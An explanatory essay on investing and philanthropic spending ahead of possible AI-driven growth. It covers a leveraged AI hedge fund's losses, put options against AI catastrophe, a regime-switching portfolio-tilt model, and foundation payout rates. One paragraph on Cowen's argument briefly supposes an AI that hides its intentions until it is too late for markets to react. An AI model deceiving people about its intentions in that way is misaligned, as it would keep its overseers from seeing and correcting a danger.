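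Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI. By June 2026 it had gained more than 1,000% since its launch less than two years earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) says the fund grew to $45 billion of capital and reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own. In July, memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and those sales pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were betting against the same shares. On 30 July the trading firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below market prices.

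Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the quarterly loss after fees. An investor who had made 1,000% before the quarter would still have nearly four times their original stake, while someone who joined at the end of June would have lost almost two-thirds. Nvidia's shares reached a record less than ten weeks after the forced sale. The fund had concentrated on other companies, so its holdings might not have recovered as well, but by then it had sold most of its public shares and given up its leverage.

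The terms of a loan therefore matter as much as its size. A lender can't demand early repayment of a fixed-rate mortgage just because house prices have fallen, as long as the borrower keeps paying. Margin loans usually charge a variable short-term rate, which is dangerous if AI raises interest rates. Eden and colleagues warn that at a rate of 50%, an investor who had borrowed as much as they owned would lose half their own money each year to interest alone.

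Buyers of call options don't face margin calls. A call is the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a set date. Suppose a two-year right to buy at $100 costs $20. If the share reaches $200 in time, the option is worth $100. If the share is still at or below $100 when the option expires, the buyer loses the $20, even if the share reaches $200 a year later. Shorting bonds has running costs. One forum member found that it cost 4–6.4% a year to borrow shares in a fund of long-term inflation-linked Treasuries. Chow and his co-authors had calculated that shorting this fund would gain 60% if rates rose by three percentage points, but ten years of fees at 5% would use up most of that gain.

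| Trade | What makes it pay before AI arrives | What can end it too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate mortgage | Interest rates rise | The borrower loses their income and misses payments |
| Shorting long-term bonds | Yields rise | Margin calls and borrowing costs |
| AI shares bought with savings | Investors expect higher AI profits | The owner needs the money while prices are low |
| AI shares bought with a margin loan | Investors expect higher AI profits | Margin calls and rising interest costs |
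| Call options on AI shares | Shares rise far enough before the option expires | The expiry date |

Finally, people who disagree with the market may have too little money to move it. Even at its peak, Situational Awareness's capital was about 0.14% of the $32 trillion value of federal debt. Borrowing four dollars for each of its own would have raised that to 0.7%. It can also be hard to find someone to take the other side of a bet on a distant date. One investor spent nearly two months trying to bet on December 2032 interest rates through the futures market, kept improving the offer, and eventually settled for a 2029 contract. So a mispricing could last for years even if some investors had noticed it.

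### Should people who fear catastrophe bet against the market?

Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should bet on falling share prices. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he challenged effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, to make that bet. He proposed spending a small share of one's wealth on put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Buyers could collect before the catastrophe, he argued, because prices would fall "once people recognize doom might be coming, not when doom finally arrives".

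Cowen repeated the challenge in August 2026. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that shorting would lose money if AI boosted the economy enormously, as he expected, and would be pointless if AI killed everyone. Cowen suggested spending $5,000–10,000 a year on puts that pay only in a severe crash, and keeping the rest of one's money in shares (Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, 2026). This answers Chivers's first objection, since the puts would cost little in a boom. It answers the second only if markets would crash before AI killed everyone.

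Some people who fear AI think there would be no warning, because AI systems would already control the world's infrastructure by the time anyone worried. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replies that they are already worried, and that it would be strange if mounting evidence never persuaded anyone else. His reply is persuasive about gradual disasters, such as a series of growing cyberattacks, but less so about an AI that hides its intentions, because people can see that such deception is possible without being able to show investors that it is happening.

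Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, argues by contrast that people who worry about AI safety are optimistic about stocks. They believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that this might kill everyone, but the first belief matters most for share prices. The investment advice he has heard from them was mostly to buy, including Nvidia shares and options that pay if the whole market soars. He writes that the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

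*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints a portfolio model from the blog Model Thinking that supports holding shares. If shares will be worth $110 on average next year and bonds $103, a 10% chance that everyone dies lowers these averages to $99 and $92.70. Both fall by the same proportion, so the risk is a reason to save less but not to move money from shares to bonds. However, the model assumes that the risk of extinction doesn't affect how shares perform beforehand, whereas Cowen argues about a crash before extinction.

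Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how likely such a crash is. Suppose a one-year put costs $1 and pays $20 in a crash, a fair price if the chance of a crash is 5%. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next decade, and thinks half of those catastrophes would begin with a market crash, would add about half a percentage point to that yearly chance and value the put at $1.10. That small advantage could easily vanish, because sellers of crash insurance usually charge more than they expect to pay out. Someone who adds five points should value the put at $2 and buy it. Cowen's challenge is therefore strong for people who expect visible disasters soon, but not for those who fear a small chance of a sudden one.

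The puts would also not pay out in many setbacks for AI. When Nvidia lost almost half its value this autumn, the S&P 500 fell by less than 12%, so a put on the index that paid only after a 30% fall would have expired worthless.

### How the 2023 investment advice performed

The discussion by Eden and colleagues is a useful test because they named investments in advance. The participants were Will Eden, a biotech investor; Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former trader; Noah Kreutter, who worked in quantitative finance; and their host, Oliver Habryka. Kreutter suggested starting with shares in TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia. He also favoured shorting long-term bonds. Eden preferred broad index funds, because they would include whichever companies won, and would not have shorted bonds at the time.

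Habryka ended with a plan to put about half his portfolio in broad index funds, 20% in a technology or AI fund, 3–5% in each of the six shares and 2–5% in options. The others thought this was reasonable.

About a year later, a check posted under the discussion found that the six shares, weighted by company size, had returned 60% a year, far more than the S&P 500. An AI index fund that Eden had mentioned returned only 12% in 2024. According to a separate review, the advice to buy chip companies had done well, large technology companies reasonably well, and shorting long-term bonds less well.

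The 60% return needs correcting for risk. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the safe rate by its volatility (how widely returns vary). Another commenter calculated a ratio of 2.0 for the six shares, which is high. With a safe rate of 5%, it implies volatility of about 27.5%. But a hypothetical index fund that returned 30% with volatility of 12% would have a slightly higher ratio. An investor who borrowed at the safe rate to match the six shares' volatility would have earned about 62% from that fund. We therefore need to compare the six shares with the index at equal risk to judge whether they were good choices.

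One year is also a short period to judge by. With volatility of 27.5%, a portfolio that earns 20% in an average year would return 60% or more in about one year out of fourteen.

Hindsight also makes the advice look better. The check covered one participant's list and one fund, but participants had discussed solar companies, raw materials, property and cryptocurrency too, so readers who tried to follow all the advice would have had a different result. Habryka planned to put only 18–30% of his money in the six shares, so their 60% return would have added 11–18 percentage points to his whole portfolio's return.

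Even a large risk-adjusted profit would not show that markets underrate transformative AI, because chip sales can exceed investors' expectations while economic growth stays at 2%.

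## How can a portfolio tilted toward a growth acceleration be modelled?

A growth-tilted portfolio holds more than the market's share of assets that should gain if growth accelerates, and it may earn less while growth stays normal. Investors who expect faster growth than market prices imply still have to decide how large to make the tilt. A model with two states of the economy, normal growth and accelerated growth, can use an investor's beliefs to calculate what share of the portfolio to hold in assets that should gain from acceleration.

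### Two states and an arrival rate

The economy starts in a normal state. Each year it has a probability λ, the arrival rate, of moving permanently to a fast-growth state. If λ is 2%, the chance of arrival is 18% within ten years and 33% within twenty.

Economists call this a regime-switching model. In some versions, such as the one in *Optimal mean-variance portfolio selection under regime-switching-induced stock price shocks* (2025), the switch makes share prices jump. The jump is essential here because most of the profit from a tilt comes when the switch happens.

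The investor divides their money between an ordinary portfolio, such as a world index fund, and a tilted asset, such as a basket of AI shares. The index fund already contains some AI shares, so an investor with a tilt of zero still holds them at their market weight.

| Input | Meaning | Value in the basic example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Yearly probability that fast growth begins | 1%, 2% or 3% |
| Δ | How much less the tilted asset returns each year before arrival | 2 percentage points |
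| J | How many times the tilted asset multiplies at arrival, relative to the ordinary portfolio | 3 |
| Volatility in each state | How widely returns vary | Zero |
| Returns after arrival | What each asset earns once growth is fast | The same for both |
| Fees and taxes | Extra costs of holding the tilt | Zero |

If the ordinary portfolio became 1.5 times as valuable at arrival and the tilted asset became 4.5 times as valuable, J would be 4.5/1.5, or 3. The tilted asset lags before arrival because investors who want the jump have already bid up its price.

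λ has to describe faster growth, not better AI. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Yet their median forecast for growth under moderate progress was only 2.8% a year by 2050. An investor who used the 61% to set λ would tilt far too much.

### Volatility drag and the Kelly and Merton rules

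Volatility makes money grow more slowly than the average return suggests. Someone who gains 30% one year and loses 10% the next has an average return of 10%, but $100 becomes only $117, a compound return of 8.2% a year. Investors call the difference volatility drag. The compound return is roughly the average return minus half the variance (the volatility squared). In this example volatility is 20%, so half the variance is 2% and the estimated compound return is 8%. At a volatility of 40%, the drag would be about 8 percentage points a year.

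Maximising average wealth also leads to extreme bets. *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios* (2007) explains that rare events strongly influence average wealth after many periods, so it recommends maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from doubling your money equals the loss from halving it, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, the rule is to stake 20% of your wealth each time. Your wealth then grows by about 2% per bet over many bets. Staking 40% each time would slowly shrink it, even though each bet has a positive average return.

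The economist Robert Merton derived a similar rule for shares. If prices don't jump, the best share of wealth to hold in a risky asset is

(average return – safe rate) / (γ × variance)

where γ is risk aversion. If shares return 5 points more than bonds and have 20% volatility, the best holding is 0.05/0.04, or 125% of wealth, when γ is 1. That is the Kelly rule, and it requires borrowing. At γ = 2 the best holding is 62.5%.

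Many investors hold only a fraction of the Kelly amount. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) notes that the full Kelly portfolio almost surely ends up ahead of any rival in the long run, but with large swings along the way. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) treats holding half the Kelly amount as the same as having a γ of 2. It adds that a rational investor would never hold more than the full amount, though this is true only if γ is at least 1.

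### The best share in the basic example

Suppose an investor with γ = 1 puts a share w of their money into the tilted asset and keeps that share constant. Before arrival, the tilt costs them wΔ a year. At arrival, it multiplies their wealth by 1 + w(J – 1), relative to someone who holds only the ordinary portfolio. The expected yearly gain in log wealth from tilting is therefore

λ ln(1 + w(J – 1)) – wΔ

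The gain is largest where a slightly bigger tilt would add as much from the jump as it costs in lower returns:

λ(J – 1) / (1 + w(J – 1)) = Δ

Solving for the best share gives

w = λ/Δ – 1/(J – 1)

With Δ = 2% and J = 3, this becomes λ/0.02 – 0.5.

| Arrival rate λ | Best share in the tilted asset | Expected gain in log wealth per year | Chance of no arrival in 20 years | Shortfall after 20 years without arrival |
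|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0 | 82% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.4 points | 67% | 18% |
| 3% | 100% | 1.3 points | 55% | 33% |

The allocation is very sensitive to λ. Raising the arrival rate from 1% to 3% a year, which raises the chance of arrival within a decade from about 10% to 26%, moves the formula's allocation to the tilted asset from 0% to 100%. Reasonable people could easily disagree about λ by that much.

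The table also shows that even a good tilt usually underperforms. At λ = 2%, the investor has a two-in-three chance of being 18% behind an ordinary investor after twenty years. The tilt is worthwhile because they would have about twice as much as the ordinary investor if growth took off.

### Why a tilt requires disagreement with the market

A risk-neutral investor cares only about average returns. If all investors were risk-neutral, they would bid up the tilted asset until its yearly cost equalled the average gain from the jump:

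Δ = λₘ(J – 1)

Here λₘ is the market's own arrival rate. With Δ = 2% and J = 3, it is 1%, which is why an investor who also believes in 1% has no reason to tilt. Substituting this into the condition for the best share gives

1 + w(J – 1) = λ/λₘ

The left side is the multiple by which the investor's wealth grows at arrival, relative to the ordinary portfolio. Someone who thinks arrival is twice as likely as the market does should hold enough to double their relative wealth if it happens. With J = 3, that takes a 50% holding. If J were 5, the asset would cost 4 points a year in the same market, and a 25% holding would be enough.

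So a bigger jump can be a reason to hold less of an asset. Liu, Longstaff and Pan (2002) also found this in *Dynamic Asset Allocation With Event Risk*. In their example, investors generally hold less of an asset whose price can jump, even if it can only jump upwards, because the jumps make returns more variable without raising the average.

At λ = 0.5%, the formula gives –25%. A sceptic should bet against the tilted asset, or at least hold less of it than the index does.

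Real markets aren't risk-neutral, so we can't infer investors' beliefs directly from Δ. In Chen's model, with a 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough and no extinction risk, AI shares return 3.8 percentage points less than other shares in years without a breakthrough. His equations imply that in the year of a breakthrough, AI shares would gain about 150% and other shares about 30%. At those prices, the two groups would have the same average return only if the yearly chance were about 3%. This is higher than the model's 1% because the prices include what households will pay for insurance. An investor whose income was safe from AI would expect a higher average return from AI shares only if they thought a breakthrough was more than three times as likely as it is in the model.

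### Risk aversion, fees and taxes

Log wealth corresponds to γ = 1, and most people are more cautious. If an investor has γ = 2 and judges results one year at a time, the best share at λ = 2% falls from 50% to 21%. This assumes the ordinary portfolio's value doesn't change when the acceleration arrives. If it doubled, the investor would already be rich in the fast-growth state, and the best tilt would be zero. With γ = 1, the best share doesn't depend on what happens to the ordinary portfolio.

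Fees add to Δ. A fund of AI shares that charges 0.5 points a year more than an index fund raises Δ to 2.5 points, which lowers the best share from 50% to 30% when λ is 2%. Taxes reduce J. If a government takes 20% of the extra gain at arrival, J falls from 3 to 2.6 and the best share falls from 50% to 38%. With both the fee and the tax, the best share is about 18%. Investors who must sell shares at a profit to pay for the tilt may also owe tax immediately.

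### Adding ordinary volatility

AI shares swing more than the market does. Suppose the tilted asset moves up and down with the ordinary portfolio but also has independent swings of its own, with a yearly volatility of s. Volatility drag then adds ws² to the cost of a slightly larger tilt, and the best share satisfies

Δ + ws² = λ(J – 1) / (1 + w(J – 1))

| Extra volatility s | Best share at λ = 2% | Best share at λ = 3% |
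|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 35% | 64% |
| 20% | 21% | 37% |
| 30% | 13% | 23% |

This is a special case of a formula in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios for Jump Diffusions* (Garivaltis, 2018) for any number of assets whose prices both fluctuate and jump.

An investor who ignores volatility can end up worse off than if they had not tilted at all. At λ = 2% and s = 20%, using the basic formula and holding 50% would lower expected log wealth by about 0.1 points a year compared with not tilting. Holding 21% would raise it by about 0.2 points. This gain is small, so an investor who is unsure of the inputs loses little by tilting less than the formula suggests.

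### Leverage

Borrowing to buy more of an asset multiplies the average gain by the amount of leverage, but multiplies the variance by the square of that amount. Suppose cash returns 3% a year, and the asset the portfolio is tilted toward returns an average of 9% a year with 30% volatility before the growth acceleration arrives. Suppose also that the acceleration has a 2% chance of arriving each year and would triple the asset's value.

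| Tilted asset as a share of wealth | Compound return before arrival | Long-run growth including the chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| 83% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 200% | –3.0% | 0.2% |

The best holding would be 67% if there were no chance of arrival. A 2% chance of tripling raises it to 83%, still without borrowing. A holding of 200% would eliminate almost all of the portfolio's growth, even if the investor's assumptions were all correct.

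Sudden falls are worse, because the investor can't sell on the way down. Garivaltis gives an example in which a share with 15% volatility also jumps about once a year, and each jump is equally likely to double or halve its price. An investor who ignored the jumps would hold 2.27 times their wealth in the share and go bankrupt the first time it halved. Under the Kelly rule for jumps, they would hold 58.5% of their wealth in it.

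If a price might suddenly fall by half, an investor must hold less than twice their wealth in the asset to be sure of not losing everything. If the price might suddenly triple, a short seller must short less than half their wealth. Liu and colleagues found that investors should reduce their exposure to shares significantly even when large jumps are very rare. They suggest that put options could let investors use more leverage safely, depending on what the options cost.

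A fall spread over several weeks can still ruin a leveraged investor. Nvidia shares fell 47.5% in six weeks this autumn. Someone who had bought twice their wealth in the shares just before the fall, and avoided a margin call, would have lost 95% of their money.

### If growth arrives but the tilted asset fails

The basic example assumes the investor has picked the right asset. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* finds that early leaders were often disrupted in nearly every past boom of this kind. The fund manager Vanguard (2025) notes that many Nasdaq favourites of the 1990s faded even as people kept adopting the internet. As recently as 2013, Nvidia was the 380th-largest company in the S&P 500.

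Suppose that at arrival the tilted asset has a 75% chance of tripling relative to the ordinary portfolio and a 25% chance of halving. With no ordinary volatility, the best share satisfies

Δ = λ[0.75 × 2/(1 + 2w) – 0.25 × 0.5/(1 – 0.5w)]

At λ = 2%, it falls from 50% to 16%. If the chance of failure is 50%, tilting is worthwhile only if λ is above about 2.7%.

Diversification helps if the investor can buy the eventual winner along with the other candidates. Suppose one of five companies will rise elevenfold relative to the ordinary portfolio when the acceleration arrives, while the other four only keep pace with that portfolio. An investor who picks one company at random has an 80% chance of missing the jump, but an equal holding in all five is certain to triple relative to the ordinary portfolio. A basket of public shares doesn't help, however, if the winner is a private company.

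### If growth accelerates gradually

A slow acceleration weakens the case for tilting in advance, because investors can wait until they see it. *Risk-sensitive investment in a finite-factor model* (2014) studies investors who can always observe which state the economy is in. If prices don't jump when the state changes, an investor who maximises expected log wealth should use the Merton rule for the current state, however likely a change is.

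Suppose the tilted asset triples in two equal steps. It rises by 73% before the investor can tell that growth has accelerated, and by another 73% afterwards. Only the first step is a reason to tilt early, so J is effectively 1.73. At λ = 2%, the best tilt is now zero, and at λ = 3% it is 13%. An investor who waits can capture the second step only if others are slow to notice the acceleration, since otherwise they would bid up the price at once.

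The next table collects the effects of these changes. The last row combines extra volatility with a chance of failure.

| Change to the basic example | Best share at λ = 2% | Best share at λ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Extra fee of 0.5 points a year | 30% | 70% |
| 20% tax on the extra gain | 38% | 88% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 21% | 37% |
| Extra volatility of 20% | 21% | 37% |
| 25% chance that the tilted asset halves | 16% | 41% |
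| 50% chance that the tilted asset halves | 0% | 4% |
| Half of the rise comes after investors can see it | 0% | 13% |
| Extra volatility of 20% and a 25% chance of halving | 8% | 20% |

Each of these changes reduces the tilt. Only a higher λ, a higher J or a lower Δ would increase it, so an investor who wants to hold a large share needs strong reasons to disagree with the market about at least one of these parameters.

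### Simulating the model

Once the model includes volatility, taxes and possible failure, simulation is easier than algebra. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to generate thousands of possible futures. For each future and each year, a program would:

1. Draw a random number to decide whether fast growth begins, if it hasn't already.
2. Draw a return for each asset from the distribution for the current state.
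3. If growth has just accelerated, apply the jump, or the loss if the tilted asset fails.
4. Subtract fees, taxes and any spending.
5. Buy or sell enough of the tilted asset to restore the chosen share, and record the investor's wealth.

Running the program with the same random numbers but different values of w shows which share gives the highest average log wealth. It is sensible to start with zero volatility, where the results should match the formulas. In the basic example with λ = 2% and w = 50%, the tilted portfolio should be 15% ahead of the ordinary one on average after twenty years, but 18% behind at the median. Reporting only the average would hide that most investors who tilted ended up worse off for it.

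Simulating more futures makes the results more precise, but it doesn't make the inputs more accurate. A modeller can include doubt about λ by drawing a different value for each future. Suppose the investor thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The average is 2%, so the best share starts at 50%. If twenty years pass without an acceleration, the lower value looks more likely, so the average falls to about 1.6% and the best share falls to 28%, an adjustment that a fixed tilt leaves out.

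### What a backtest can't show

A backtest applies an investment rule to past prices to see how it would have performed. A backtest can't measure J, because no modern economy has entered the fast-growth state. It is also nearly useless for estimating the other inputs.

A century without an arrival hardly narrows down λ. If the true rate were 3% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no arrivals in a hundred years, so the record is compatible with any rate from zero to about 3%. In the basic example, that range includes both the rate at which the investor should hold none of the tilted asset and the rate at which they should hold only that asset. The past century may not be relevant anyway, because for most of it nobody had AI that could do much work.

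Δ is just as hard to measure. If the tilted asset's return differs from the market's by about 20 points in a typical year, ten years of data give an average with a standard error of 6.3 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point, enough to distinguish a 2-point shortfall from zero, would take 400 years of data.

Recent data could even give Δ the wrong sign. If AI shares have beaten the market for years without any acceleration, a backtest would show that the insurance has a negative cost, and the formula would have no sensible answer. The shares more likely did well because investors became more optimistic about AI companies' profits, and that optimism can't keep rising forever.

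A backtest can still give a rough idea of volatility, how closely AI shares move with the market, and how a leveraged portfolio would have performed in past crashes. But Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, which covers Norway's sovereign wealth fund, warns that future crises may differ from past ones. The fund's managers therefore also construct hypothetical scenarios. They estimate how each scenario would change interest rates, dividend growth and the premiums investors demand, then calculate the effect on each holding.

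### How published scenarios compare

Published models from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how extreme an outcome they allow. Vanguard's December 2025 outlook gives three AI scenarios for US shares over ten years:

| Scenario | Probability | Yearly return on US shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect is stronger than expected | 10% | 8–10% |
| AI raises US growth to about 3% | 60% | 5–7% |
| AI disappoints | 30% | –2% to 2% |

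The best scenario is far milder than the jump in the two-state example. US shares would be worth only about a third more after ten years at 9% a year than at 6%.

We can use these figures to choose between shares and bonds. Vanguard expects bonds to return about 4% a year. If we take the middle of each range and ignore other volatility, an investor with γ = 1 would put about 97% of their money in shares, while one with γ = 2 and the same forecasts would put in about half.

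Vanguard also thinks investors should tilt away from AI companies, even if AI transforms the economy. It favours high-quality bonds, cheaper "value" shares and shares in developed countries outside the US, because it expects new competitors to reduce technology companies' profits and the benefits to spread to firms that use AI. Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026) repeats the advice but acknowledges that value shares have done worse so far than in previous technology cycles. If Vanguard is right, a basket of AI companies is the wrong asset to use for the tilt in the model.

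Vanguard's main forecasting model runs 10,000 simulations for each type of asset, using relationships estimated from data that go back as far as 1960. The company warns that the model may underestimate extreme losses that didn't occur in that period, and the same must be true of extreme gains.

Other asset managers publish even less about explosive growth. *Capital market assumptions*, written by Paramaguru, Balan and colleagues for Capital Group, includes an "Unbounded AI" scenario for productivity but gives no share returns for it. Its main forecast is US growth of 2.4% a year over twenty years. The Australian newsletter Firstlinks describes a deliberately extreme boom in which an industrial revolution takes only months. Norges Bank Investment Management models a crash but no boom. It estimates that if AI spending failed to raise productivity, the fund it manages would lose 35% overall,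 with its shares losing 53% and its bonds gaining 10%.

Academic models allow larger jumps. Wachter and Wachter simulated 10,000 futures with a 4% chance each year after 2030 of another 2.7-fold boom in AI productivity. In 44% of them, no further boom happened by 2050. Chen considers yearly chances of 1% or less. Korinek and colleagues don't model share prices, so even their extreme scenario gives no value for J.

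None of these figures can be used in the formula without adjustment. Wachter and Wachter's 2.7 measures productivity in the AI sector, not the price of AI shares relative to other shares, and competition or new companies could make the jump in that price much smaller. An investor who used λ = 4% and J = 2.7 with a cost of 2 points a year would get a best allocation of about 140% of the portfolio, but this assumes that shareholders receive the whole gain and that the market has barely priced it in.

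Asset managers disagree even about ordinary returns. Vanguard expects US shares to return 4–5% a year over ten years, and Paramaguru and colleagues expect 6.1% over twenty. J.P. Morgan expects 7.5% from large US companies over 10–15 years, 0.8 points more than it forecast a year earlier, according to a Korean news report by 윤 (2026), *JP모간 "AI 투자 확대에 장기 기대수익률 상승⋯美 대형주 7.5%"*. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by about 3 points, more than the 2-point Δ that the basic example depends on.

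## How does a fund's capital compound when growth and spending change?

The choice of assets, as in the two-state model, determines what a fund earns, but the fund's size also depends on how much it spends. If a fund earns a return r and spends a share s of its wealth each year, its wealth grows at r – s. If the economy grows at g, the fund's share of the economy grows at r – s – g. A foundation that earns 5% and spends 4% grows by 1% a year, but in an economy growing by 2%, its share shrinks by 1% a year.

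### Wealth and share of the economy

Suppose a fund has 25 ordinary years in which it earns 5% and spends 4%, while the economy grows by 2%. Growth then jumps to 20% for ten years. The fund's return rises to 22%, and it still spends 4%. With continuous compounding, its wealth grows by a factor of

e^(25 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.18) = e^2.05 = 7.8

and its share of the economy changes by a factor of

e^(–25 × 0.01 – 10 × 0.02) = e^–0.45 = 0.64

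| | After 25 ordinary years | After the boom, if the fund earns 22% | After the boom, if the fund earns 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 1.6 times | 12 times | 12 times |
| Fund's wealth | 1.3 times | 7.8 times | 17 times |
| Fund's share, compared with the start | 78% | 64% | 142% |

Earning 30% instead of 22% for ten years more than doubles the fund's final value. Cutting spending from 4% to 1.7% for all 35 years would have the same effect.

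Wealth matters for a fund that buys things an economy can make more of, such as food, medicine or computing power, while share matters for one that competes for scarce things, such as political influence or city-centre land. If wages rise with the economy, share also matters for a fund that pays people. A charity whose wealth had grown 7.8-fold could then hire only 64% as many researchers as before.

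Over long periods, a fund's wealth can grow far more than its share of the economy. In a podcast interview about whether donors should wait before giving (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell and his hosts consider a fund that earns 7% a year for 200 years and spends nothing. Its wealth grows about 750,000-fold. If its return is two percentage points above economic growth, its share of the economy grows only 52-fold.

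Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise a fund's share. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 1, r – g equals other people's impatience plus any extinction risk, however fast the economy grows. To gain share, a fund must spend at a rate below r – g, take more risk than other investors or own better assets.

### The best spending rate

The Ramsey rule can also tell a fund how much to spend. If each extra dollar of the fund's spending does less good than the last, at a rate set by γ, the best plan is for spending to grow by (r – ρ)/γ a year. When the return is constant, the best plan also spends a constant share of wealth, so spending grows as fast as wealth does, at r – s. Therefore

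r – s = (r – ρ)/γ

s = r – (r – ρ)/γ

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an equivalent formula for charities. With ρ = 1%, it gives these spending rates:

| γ | Best spending rate at a 5% return | Best spending rate at a 22% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 8% |
| 2 | 3% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 15% |

A higher return is a reason to wait, because each dollar saved becomes more dollars later, but also a reason to spend now, because the fund will be so rich later that an extra dollar will do little. At γ = 1 these reasons cancel exactly, so the fund should spend a fraction ρ of its capital each year whatever it earns. When returns rise, the fund should spend a larger share if γ is above 1 and a smaller share if γ is below 1. Below 1, the formula can give a negative spending rate. This happens with γ = 0.5, ρ = 1% and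 a 5% return, where waiting another year is always better, so there is no best plan.

If a fund's impact depends on its share of the economy, the formula uses r – g, the fund's return minus economic growth, instead of r. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, the best spending rate is then 2% in the ordinary years and 1.5% in the boom with a 22% return. In the same boom, a fund that buys medicine would therefore almost quadruple its spending rate, while a fund that buys political influence would cut its rate slightly.

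### Extinction, expropriation and drift

If a charity cares equally about people in every year, its ρ is only the yearly chance that its money will stop doing good. That could happen because humanity dies out, a government seizes the money, or later managers spend it on something the founder wouldn't have wanted ("value drift").

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* collects rough figures for these risks from 2020 and earlier. One set of estimates has a median extinction risk of 0.13% a year. Trammell's quick look at old institutions suggested that expropriation and value drift together end about 0.5% of them each year. The essay puts the chance that AI makes money useless, through extinction or extreme abundance, at between 0.1% and 3% a year. If the figure for AI is 1.5%, ρ is about 2%, and the best spending rate at γ = 1 is also about 2%. Individual donors are far less reliable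 than institutions, as surveys of people in the effective altruism movement suggest that about 10% a year stop giving.

The AI figure is now the most important one and the most out of date. Someone who sees a 50% chance that money will become useless within ten years should use about 7% a year for that risk alone, but this is the right spending rate only if the risk stays that high. Suppose the total risk is 5% a year for ten years and 1% a year after that. At γ = 1, a fund should now spend about 1.5% of its wealth a year, because it has a 61% chance of reaching a long, safer period in which the money would still be useful. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* also found that a temporarily high risk barely changes current spending in one model, while in another the fund should spend at the current risk rate, and it does not resolve this conflict.

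The best spending rate also depends on whether other investors see the same danger. With γ = 2, an extra 1% yearly risk of extinction raises that rate by half a percentage point if they ignore the risk, and by a full point if they demand a one-point higher return because of it.

These calculations assume that the fund can't change the risk. *Giving now vs later for existential risk* considers money that could reduce it, and concludes from a stylised model that giving now is better only if the yearly chance of extinction exceeds the interest rate. At a 5% return, that chance would have to be above 5% a year, which is a high threshold.

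### Spending before an expected boom

A fund that expects high returns later may want to change its spending today. Suppose its managers know that returns will be 5% a year for 25 years, 22% for the next ten, and 5% again afterwards. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, they should spend 3.9% of the fund a year now, instead of the 3% they would spend if returns stayed at 5%, and 6.1% just before the boom starts. They should spend more before the boom because the money they saved would mostly be spent when the fund was already rich.

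A permanent boom with a 2% chance of starting each year also raises today's best rate to 3.9%. With γ = 1, the expected boom does not change the best rate. With γ = 0.75 and ρ = 3%, the ten-year boom lowers today's best rate from 2.3% to 1.7%. So anyone who calls a coming boom an obvious reason to save is assuming that γ is below 1, or that the boom will bring unusually good opportunities to give.

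### Foundations with fixed payout rules

Few foundations use such a formula. Mintz and Hagle explain in *Perpetuity or Bust* that US law has required private foundations to pay out a minimum share of their assets since 1969. The minimum was originally 6% and has been 5% since 1976. Many foundations aim to pay out about 5% of their average assets over the past two or three years, so that grants don't swing with the stock market.

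At a 5% return, this rule keeps a foundation's wealth roughly constant, while its share of an economy growing by 2% falls by 39% over 25 years. If returns rise to 22% in a boom, a foundation that pays out 5% of its average assets over three years spends only about 3.9% of its current assets, and it might have to pay out more to meet the legal minimum. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, it should spend 11.5%.

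A lower payout rate eventually produces larger grants. Mintz and Hagle cite a study of hypothetical foundations from 1950 onwards, in which one that paid out 5% overtook one that paid out 6% after about 19 years. The compounding formula gives almost the same answer, ln(6/5)/0.01, or 18 years. This formula doesn't include the rate of return, so a boom wouldn't make the crossover happen sooner.

Some funders have chosen to spend faster. The MacArthur Foundation, where both Mintz and Hagle work, set a minimum payout of 6% for two years in response to cuts in US government funding. The Gates Foundation plans to spend all its money over twenty years. A fund that earned 5% and spent a constant amount over that period could pay out 7.9% of its original value each year, but by year 15 it would have only 35% of that value left. If a boom began then, the fund would gain much less from it than a permanent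 foundation would.

### The case for patience

Trammell, who works at Epoch AI and Stanford University, thinks that philanthropists usually spend too soon. His main argument is that market returns include a reward for waiting, because most investors are impatient. If a fund earns 6% a year and the cost of doing the same amount of good rises 4% a year, a donor who doesn't mind waiting can do about 2% more good by giving next year. In his land example, a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so a patient buyer can get ownership after the first century for the remaining 10%.

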